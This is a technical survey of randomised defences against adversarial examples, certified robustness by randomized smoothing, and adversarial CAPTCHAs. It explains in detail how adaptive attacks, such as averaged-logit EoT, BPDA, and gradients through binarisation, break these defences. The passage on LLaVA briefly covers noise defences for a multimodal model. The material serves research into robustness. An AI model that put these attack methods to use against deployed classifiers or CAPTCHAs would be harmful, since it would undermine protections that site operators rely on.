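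Standard EoT calculates a separate loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw class scores, $z$, over the copies and then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

$$\max_{j\neq y}F_j-F_y,\qquad F=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}z\big(t(x+\delta;\theta_i)\big)$$

This is closer to the defence, which also averages before choosing a label. It also avoids converting scores into probabilities, which can make the gradient vanish when the network is very confident.

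The researchers also gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through ResNet's shortcuts, which carry a signal past some of its layers. They added momentum, so that each step follows running averages of earlier gradients as well as the newest one. All three changes mattered. Accuracy was 51 per cent without momentum, and 23 per cent with momentum but without the new loss.

Standard EoT applies the transformations in a different order for each copy. Using the same order for all copies within a step also strengthened the attack, reducing accuracy under EoT from 70.8 to 51.4 per cent. The variance of the gradient's signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, where the maximum of 1 means that each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. If all pixels behaved alike, a single draw would have the more common sign about 59 per cent of the time at a variance of 0.97 and 62 per cent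 at 0.94. Over hundreds of steps, this small improvement can make a large difference.

The choice of loss probably matters for reasons besides variance. Averaging over more draws reduces variance, but increasing the number from 5 to 20 did not help the standard attack, which left accuracy at about 75 per cent in both cases. With the new loss, the same increase lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 62.5 per cent.

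### The result on CIFAR-10

Random transformations did better on CIFAR-10. The tuned defence kept 29.9 per cent accuracy under the new attack, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Its accuracy under the standard EoT attack was within four points of this, so the first evaluation would have been only slightly misleading.

Sitawarin and colleagues then added adversarial training to the random defence, using 50 steps of their attack for each update. Accuracy under attack rose to 41.3 per cent. Two networks with adversarial training and no randomness reached 45.3 and 46.9 per cent. All of these models had 81 to 82 per cent accuracy on clean images. The random defence was therefore somewhat less accurate under attack, and it also needed many passes through the network for each image.

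On Imagenette, adversarial training raised the random defence's accuracy under attack only from 6.3 to 8.7 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' method. As with FGSM, training against a weak attack gives weak protection. The new attack took more than a thousand steps to level off, so the 50 steps used in training produced examples that were too easy. Training with a thousand steps might work better, but it required too much computation for the researchers to try.

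Other results for BaRT show a similar contrast. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites 29 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a customised white-box attack and describes BaRT as one of the few defences to retain some robustness. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks with a budget of only 4/255 reduce BaRT's accuracy to close to zero on four other networks.

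### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Almost none did so in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and showed that every one was substantially less robust than claimed. The designers of 12 of them confirmed the results.

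One of the defences, ME-Net, randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers tested it with BPDA and restarted the attack from several random points, but did not average the gradient over different sets of discarded pixels. Averaging over 40 sets at each step lowered accuracy from 35 to 15 per cent. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50 to 32 per cent, which is lower than the more than 40 per cent that the same network design reaches with adversarial training alone.

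Another defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's predictions. The original evaluation used an adaptive attack that generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged them, which left accuracy at about 57 per cent. Averaging weak attacks does not produce a strong one, so Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated the gradient through the whole blending process at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, close to the network's 42.5 per cent without the defence.

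Even a carefully designed test can fail because of its loss function. One defence gave each class its own detector, which could reject an image that did not seem to belong to it. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to fool only the detector for that label. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong classes, so it could waste effort on the wrong detector. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

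Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an attack should be as simple as possible, cover every part of the defence that affects the answer, and use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. They also warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, and give an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences, and succeeded only partially on two that they broke completely.

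### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Gao and colleagues argue that training the network on transformed images undermines the defence, because if the network's output is the same under every transformation, the transformations no longer disrupt an attack.

They show this with a simple model in which the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate, and voting over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness.

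The table applies their formulas with $\sigma=1$ and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5. They measure robustness only among inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. The last column multiplies this robustness by the accuracy without an attack.

| | Accuracy without attack | Share of these still right under attack | Share of all inputs right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
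| Random shift, no training | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, with training | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Training and voting over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift never helps when all inputs are counted. It seems to help in the middle column, until training and voting remove the benefit. The shift causes errors on inputs that were already easy to attack, so the remaining inputs look more robust.

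Real networks followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested a reduced version of BaRT, with up to six transformations, on Imagenette. Further training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images to more than 90 per cent, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

This argument concerns the random draws at test time, but training on transformed images can still make the network itself more robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random step and attacked the network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10 per cent, although it had never been trained on adversarial examples. The tuned defence's robustness on CIFAR-10 may also come from training on transformed images.

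Fixing the random draws is a more direct test. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this for three defences by using the same noise for every image, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). The random and fixed versions of one defence were almost equally robust. Another defence votes over noisy copies, and the difference between its two versions disappeared at about five copies.

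The third, DiffPure, tries to remove the attacker's change by adding noise to an image and then removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It kept 88 per cent accuracy with fresh noise each time, 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 per cent when it alternated between two. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise could be a real benefit of randomness, or the random version may have been harder to attack properly.

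### The attacker's costs and repeated tries

Defenders reply that randomness makes attacks require more computation even if it cannot stop them. NVIDIA describes the computation needed to attack BaRT as prohibitive. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against inputs designed to make vision transformers run slowly, uses random resizing partly because an attacker would have to average over many draws. The paper acknowledges that too much randomness would lower accuracy on clean images. The defence also relies on rounding to obstruct gradients, which BPDA was designed to get around.

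With ten draws per step, a thousand steps of Sitawarin and colleagues' attack need 10,000 gradient calculations for one image, whereas PGD often uses fewer than 100 on an ordinary network. But an attacker needs this extra computation only for the images that matter, while the defender has to run the network 20 times on every image it receives. Athalye and colleagues also reject computing time as a measure of robustness, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

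Randomness is more useful against an attacker who has only black-box access and can send few inputs, because each of the model's answers depends partly on chance. This makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a change to the image has helped. Gao and colleagues agree but point out that an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the model's answers and then average over them on another computer.

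Defenders also object to how some attackers count successes. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a random defence should be judged by its average answer over many draws, since an image that fools the model once may have done so only because of an unlucky draw. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model's usual behaviour.

An attacker who needs only one success, however, can resubmit an image until a random draw causes an error. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the model classifies an image correctly on 95 per cent of independent tries, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition gains nothing against a model that always uses the same noise, because it gives the same answer to the same image every time. Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect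 on CIFAR-10 with a model that classifies each image by a vote over noisy copies. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated tries brought its accuracy below that of the version with fixed noise. The risk is much greater for a website that lets visitors submit the same image repeatedly than for a camera that captures an object only once.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose random defences and now usually test them with EoT, but this may not be enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines defences like DiffPure and argues that EoT resembles preparing an attack on one model and using it on another, because the random draws at test time differ from those used in the attack. Averaging over draws gave better gradients than a single draw, but they still approximated the best attack direction poorly.

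Two papers from June 2026 claim only limited protection. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* added noise to the images given to LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. The noise still helped against attacks that averaged over it, but not against fully adaptive white-box attacks, and the paper recommends the method only against black-box attackers. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, which averages over randomly altered views of an image, claims protection only against adversarial examples made for another model.

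*DRIFT* reports that its defence remains accurate under attacks that combine PGD with BPDA and EoT. Those attacks ran for only 40 steps, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed a thousand or more against random transformations.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new random defence, measured with EoT and AutoAttack's mode for random models. Accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, and a black-box attack lowered it less than the white-box one did, which suggests that the defence does not simply block gradients. The 76.6 per cent figure is still weak evidence of robustness, because the same mode of AutoAttack left Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned Imagenette defence at 88.6 per cent accuracy, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3 per cent.

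## Guarantees obtained from random noise

Random noise can give provable robustness against an attacker who may change an image only by a limited amount. In randomized smoothing, a program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that no change to the image below a certain length can alter the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker guarantee of the same kind. Defences such as BaRT also classify randomly altered copies, but the only evidence reported for their robustness is that particular attacks failed.

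### The vote and its radius

The method starts with an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier. The defender trains it on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, because a network that has seen only clean images often misreads noisy ones. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give a noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

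Suppose that $f$ gives the label $A$ to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every altered image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)=-2.33$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16.

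If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length is enough to turn one value from black to white. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly moves each one by $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step scale. The noise moves a typical value by about 128 steps, far more than the changes it protects against.

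### Why no attack inside the radius succeeds

The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud centred on $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ returns $A$ on at least a fraction $p_A$ of the first cloud. The proof is based on the worst case, which is the network that meets this condition but returns $A$ least often on the shifted cloud.

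That network should make its errors where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original one. For Gaussian noise, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and errs on everything beyond it. On the shifted cloud, it returns $A$ with probability

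$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The right-hand side equals $R$ when $p_B=1-p_A$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the share of votes for $A$ from 99 to 91 per cent, and a change of length 1 can lower it to 63 per cent. With more than two labels, the same argument also limits how many votes the runner-up can gain.

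The radius $R$ is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any longer change, some network with the same vote shares would give a different answer. If $f$ is linear, smoothing does not change its answers, and $R$ equals the distance to the boundary, which Ford and colleagues calculated from the error rate in noise.

The proof covers every change shorter than $R$, however the attacker found it. An attacker who knows the weights, the noise level and the voting rule can use expectation over transformation to find such a change that reduces the share of votes for $A$, but cannot bring it below half. The program must still draw fresh noise for each input, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could choose a change that fools the network on those particular noisy copies.

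However, an attacker can stop the system from answering. In practice, the program counts a limited number of votes and abstains if the leading label is not clearly ahead. In the example, a change of length 1.1 could reduce the share for $A$ to 55 per cent, and a vote among 100 copies would then usually be too close to decide. The guarantee prevents a change of label, but this is little help if the system must give an answer.

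### Estimating the vote shares

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from samples. Their program first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to choose a candidate label. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how many receive that label. A standard statistical formula converts this count into a lower limit for $p_A$ with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the limit is above one half, the program sets $p_B=1-p_A$ and reports the radius; otherwise it abstains.

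The number of copies restricts the radius even when every vote agrees. If all $n$ copies receive the same label and the allowed chance of a wrong certificate is $\alpha$, then

$$p_A\ge\alpha^{1/n}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.001$, the largest radius that can be certified is $2.5\,\sigma$ with 1,000 noisy copies and $3.8\,\sigma$ with 100,000, so a hundred times more computation extends it by only about half.

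*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it requires many more copies. The formula suggests that the increase is often modest. Even with the number of copies kept at 100,000, reducing $\alpha$ to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from 3.8 to $3.6\,\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues also found that their results depended little on $\alpha$. Still, no finite sample can reduce the chance to zero, so *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. This gives a guarantee without sampling, and the paper scales the method to networks with billions of weights.

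Computation is the more serious obstacle. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 pictures of the usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026). Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of a picture, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of unaltered pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent.

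### Certified accuracy and denoising

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy at that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, using a network that classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. At a radius of 3, their best noise level gave 12 per cent certified accuracy and 44 per cent accuracy on unaltered images.

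Researchers have since raised these figures mainly by removing the noise before classification. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so $f$ can consist of a denoiser followed by an ordinary image classifier. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers for this purpose in 2020 and reached only 33 per cent at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model instead and reached 71.1 per cent without training anything.

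A diffusion model learns to recover an image $x$ from a faded, noisy version:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where $\alpha_t$ now sets how much of the image remains at step $t$. To use the model for smoothing, the program picks the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$ and multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. The copy then has the form the model was trained on. Image generators usually remove noise over hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues asked for the clean image in a single step. This was faster and also gave better accuracy, because the usual process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to invent details. The single-step images were blurrier but more faithful.

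Carlini and colleagues also tested why a diffusion model works better than a denoiser built for one noise level. They trained several models on CIFAR-10 and measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. The model trained only on noise with $\sigma=0.25$ gave 79 per cent accuracy at that level but 16 per cent at $\sigma=0.5$. Training only at $\sigma=0.5$ gave 60 per cent at that level, whereas the usual training over a wide range gave 72 per cent, so varied noise in training helped even when the test used a single known level.

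Under heavy noise, even a single denoising step can produce an image of the wrong object. Later work trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's errors. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, used the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that no longer showed the right object, and accounted for these in fine-tuning. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapted adversarial training by adjusting the noise in each training image to make the denoised result as misleading as possible, then training the classifier on that result. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to give similar internal features to an image at different noise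 levels, so that it needs no separate denoiser.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not given | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

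The 74 per cent in the last row comes from only 100 pictures, so it has a margin of error of about nine points and is not clearly better than 71.1 per cent. The improvement at radius 3 is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from fine-tuning in general, because a classifier fine-tuned on images with ordinary random noise scored 22 per cent at that radius on the same 100 pictures.

The third row looks weaker than the second at small radii partly because Carlini and colleagues used a larger classifier. When Lei and colleagues reran the diffusion method with a classifier the same size as their own standard network, it scored 61.0 per cent at radius 0.5 and 41.4 per cent at radius 1. It also took almost four minutes to certify a picture using 10,000 noisy copies, compared with six seconds for their standard network. The table gives the scores of a deeper version of that network.

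Obtaining a provable guarantee still means accepting lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' best version had a certified accuracy of 65.5 per cent at radius 0.5. An adversarially trained network in Scionis and colleagues' tests was 77.1 per cent accurate under attacks limited to the same radius, but a better attack might lower that figure.

Two papers from 2026 aim to speed up certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as linear near each image so that it can calculate much of the noise's effect instead of sampling it. The paper reports nearly ten times faster certification, but its figures depend on this approximation, which makes them hard to compare with counts of real votes. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses a set of test images to correct the predicted radii. This type of correction,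 called conformal calibration, normally assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. An attacker who chooses the input can violate that assumption.

### Why small changes to every pixel are harder to certify

Most of the adversarial training results above use an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In an image with $d$ values, a change within a budget of $\varepsilon$ can have an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A smoothed classifier with radius $R$ therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only

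$$\varepsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}$$

as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, two papers from 2020 found strong evidence against Cohen and colleagues' suspicion that another type of noise might suit other norms better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studied noise drawn independently for each value from the same distribution. For a large class of such distributions, it proved that the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, a rate that Gaussian noise already achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allowed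 any noise distribution and proved that the variance needed in 99 per cent of the pixels grows in proportion to $d$, so in a large enough image the noise hides the content. This second result applies to noise that must work for every base classifier, so a method that also used knowledge of a particular network's structure might avoid the limit.

Higher resolution can increase the guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a 224-pixel image to 56 pixels and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues therefore argued that the larger image can tolerate stronger noise, which gives a larger radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the $\ell_2$ radius that contains the factor $5/\sqrt d$ multiplied by the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian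 noise, that length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the limit is roughly $5\sigma$ for an image of any size. The paper treats this limit as a similar barrier, but it is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' argument.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

Pixel noise gives almost no protection against large changes in brightness. Adding 0.4 to every value of a 224×224 colour image moves it a Euclidean distance of 155, far beyond any radius in the table. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead applies the transformation itself with random settings and takes a vote over the resulting predictions.

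This works directly for brightness because adding $b_1$ to every value and then $b_2$ is the same as adding $b_1+b_2$. If the attacker brightens the image and the defender then changes its brightness by a random amount, the total change follows the defender's bell curve, shifted by the attacker's amount. The earlier proof therefore applies to a single number, the brightness setting, and the size of the image no longer matters. With $\sigma=0.4$, a label needs about 84 per cent of the votes to be safe against any shift of up to 0.4.

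Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with another setting:

$$t\big(t(x;\alpha);\beta\big)=t(x;\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gaussian blur, contrast, and shifts that fill the gap with a mirror image also qualify. For blur, whose settings are always positive, settings drawn from an exponential distribution gave larger radii than settings drawn from a bell curve.

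Rotation does not meet this condition because it involves interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice blends them twice and gives a slightly different image from rotating it by 30 degrees once. When the defender randomly rotates an already rotated image, the set of possible results therefore differs from the set for the original image, and the simple proof does not apply.

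Li and colleagues solved this by returning to pixel noise. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles $\alpha_i$ and use Gaussian noise to find a certified radius $R_i$ around each result. They then calculate an upper limit $M$ on the $\ell_2$ distance from any angle in the range to the nearest sampled one:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\min_i\;\|t(x;\alpha)-t(x;\alpha_i)\|_2\;\le\;M$$

If the network gives the same label at every sampled angle and $M$ is smaller than every $R_i$, the label holds for all the angles in between. To calculate $M$, the program compares images on a finer grid of angles and adds a proven limit on how fast a rotated image can change. This calculation does not involve the network, so the defender can reuse the result for other networks. The same method covers scaling, which also needs interpolation.

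| Changes allowed | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Shift, up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
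| Rotation ±30 degrees, brightness ±20% and an $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

Each figure comes from 500 test images. The brightness results assume that pixel values can go beyond pure black and white, whereas cameras and image files cut them off at those limits.

Smoothing helped greatly against brightness changes on ImageNet. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 70.0 per cent, while an adaptive attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 18.4 per cent. For rotation, the main benefit was the proof, since attacks left the smoothed classifier with 37.8 per cent accuracy and an undefended network with 37.0 per cent. The smoothed classifier was also right on only 46.2 per cent of unrotated pictures, compared with 74.4 per cent for the undefended network. Certification on ImageNet took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per picture.

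A certificate for one set of changes gives no guarantee about others. Li and colleagues took networks built for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and measured their ordinary test accuracy on the most severe level of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. On CIFAR-10 the network scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for AugMix and 53.9 per cent for ordinary training. On ImageNet it scored 21.9 per cent, below AugMix at 25.7 per cent.

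Later work extended certificates to more transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh et al., 2023) certifies combinations of resolvable transformations by bounding how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change with the transformations' parameters. *GSmooth* (Hao et al., 2022) covers transformations without a simple formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation. It trains a network to imitate each transformation, adds noise inside that network and derives a certified radius for the imitation. This guarantee applies to the real transformation only if the imitation is close enough. The paper derives a bound on the imitation error and concludes that the error is negligible in practice.

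### Noise shaped by the data

All these methods require someone to list the transformations in advance. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the likely changes from the data. For each image, their program finds the 500 most similar training images and calculates the directions in which they differ most. It then adds strong noise in those directions, weaker noise in some others and none in the rest. The certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the neighbours have variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$, the region extends $r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ in that direction, where $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

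In a test on recognising smiles in photographs of faces, certified accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$ was 92 per cent with the shaped noise and 45 per cent with ordinary noise, but the two figures measure protection against different changes. Shaped noise is normally much weaker at the same $\sigma$ because the program multiplies it by the spread of the neighbouring images. It also covers at most 500 directions, so an attacker who alters pixels freely can easily leave the certified region. Niazi and colleagues designed the method for natural variation and tested it on 100 images.

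The guarantee also assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed when the image changes. A deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would look up that image's neighbours and might use noise of a different shape. The proof does not cover a vote taken with this different noise, and an attacker could try to alter the image in a way that also changes its neighbours.

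## CAPTCHA designers who adapt to the solver, and solvers who retrain

The designer of an ordinary text CAPTCHA moves first by fixing a program that distorts letters, and the attacker moves second by training a solver on that program's images. A designer who can study a trained solver can reverse this order by making adversarial CAPTCHAs. For each image, the designer calculates a perturbation that makes the solver misread the text but leaves it legible to people. The attacker can then collect these images and retrain the solver, moving second again.

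If $w_k$ are the solver's weights in round $k$, and $H(x)$ is the set of changes that people can still read through, one round of the contest is

$$\delta_k(x)=\arg\max_{\delta\in H(x)}L\big(f_{w_k}(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad w_{k+1}=\arg\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_w(x+\delta_k(x)),y\big)$$

Adversarial training has the same two steps, but one developer carries out both, thousands of times in a row. In a CAPTCHA contest, the designer carries out the first step and the solver the second, and each has to guess what the other is using. The set $H(x)$ also has no formula, so the designer has to test the images on people.

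### Keeping the text simple and the perturbation strong

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *A blessing in disguise*, compared ordinary noise with adversarial perturbations by testing how well 77 people and a character recognition program identified single characters at eight levels of each. Gaussian noise made the characters steadily harder for people but hardly affected the program. Perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method had the opposite effect, which is what a CAPTCHA designer wants.

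The advantage disappeared when the program first converted each image to pure black and white, a step called binarisation that CAPTCHA solvers commonly use. Suppose the letters have brightness 0, the background has brightness 1, and the perturbation changes each pixel by at most 0.3. Letter pixels then stay at or below 0.3 and background pixels at or above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 restores the original image exactly. Binarisation would remove much of a photograph's content, but it preserves the shapes of characters, which are all a solver needs to read text.

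Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*. Their solver read 95.87 per cent of CAPTCHAs made of four handwritten digits. Four standard methods of making adversarial examples each reduced its success rate to zero. When the solver filtered the images, binarised them or did both, its success rate with the best filter rose to between 33 and 94 per cent, depending on the attack.

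Zhang and colleagues responded by treating the filtering as part of the solver. Their program calculates gradients jointly through a smoothing filter, a differentiable approximation of binarisation and the recognition network, much as BPDA does for defences that block gradients. The table gives success rates at three levels of ordinary visual difficulty. The solver filtered and binarised every image.

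| Text difficulty | Ordinary: solver | Ordinary: people | Perturbed, filtering ignored: solver | Perturbed, filtering included: solver | Perturbed, filtering included: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100.0% | 99.0% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Medium | 91.0% | 73.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 81.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 49.0% |

Making text harder to read with the usual clutter and warping lowered people's accuracy by 43 percentage points and the solver's by 19. Perturbing easy text lowered people's accuracy by 5 points and the solver's from 100% to zero. A designer who can mislead the solver this way therefore has little reason to use heavy clutter or warping.

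Shi and colleagues tried including both filtering and binarisation in the calculation, but the perturbations became so strong that people could not read the digits. They changed the image's frequencies instead. Their program leaves the low frequencies alone, because these carry the basic shape of each digit, and alters groups of neighbouring high frequencies. This changes the edges of the digits themselves, which binarisation cannot undo.

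Without filtering, none of five solvers tested read more than 0.01 per cent of the new CAPTCHAs. With the best filter, one solver read 38.5 per cent. The redesign therefore brought the success rate well below the earlier 94 per cent, but did not make the CAPTCHA secure. A solver can find the best filter by trial and error, because the website accepts or rejects each answer.

Both teams made perturbations that people can see. Researchers trying to show that a network is fragile usually keep the change invisible, but website visitors already expect distorted letters. In Shi and colleagues' test, 125 volunteers solved 92.8 per cent of ordinary four-digit CAPTCHAs and 88.0 per cent of adversarial ones, taking 8.6 seconds on average for either kind. With six digits, the rates were 87.2 and 82.2 per cent.

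### Solvers the designer has never seen

A website does not know which network will try to read its images. The designer can train a substitute and hope that images which fool it also fool the real solver. To improve the chances, Zhang and colleagues made each perturbation against four networks at once. If $J_k(x)$ is the list of raw character scores from network $k$, their program attacks the average

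$$F(x)=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}J_k(x)$$

A perturbation that misleads four differently built networks is more likely to mislead a fifth.

The solver also reads whole strings. Recognition networks of the kind Zhang and colleagues studied divide a four-character image into about twelve slices, give each slice a character or a blank, and then merge repeated characters and delete the blanks. The designer can choose one or more characters to disrupt. If $b_i$ is the wrong character that the designer wants in place of character $i$, and $F_j^{(i)}$ is the score for character $j$ at that place, the program looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

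$$\|x'-x\|_2+\lambda\sum_i\Big[\max_{j\ne b_i}F_j^{(i)}(x')-F_{b_i}^{(i)}(x')\Big]^+$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero once every chosen wrong character has the highest score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A single wrong character is enough to make the answer wrong, but disrupting several gives the designer a margin in case the real solver resists some of the changes. It also makes the text harder for people.

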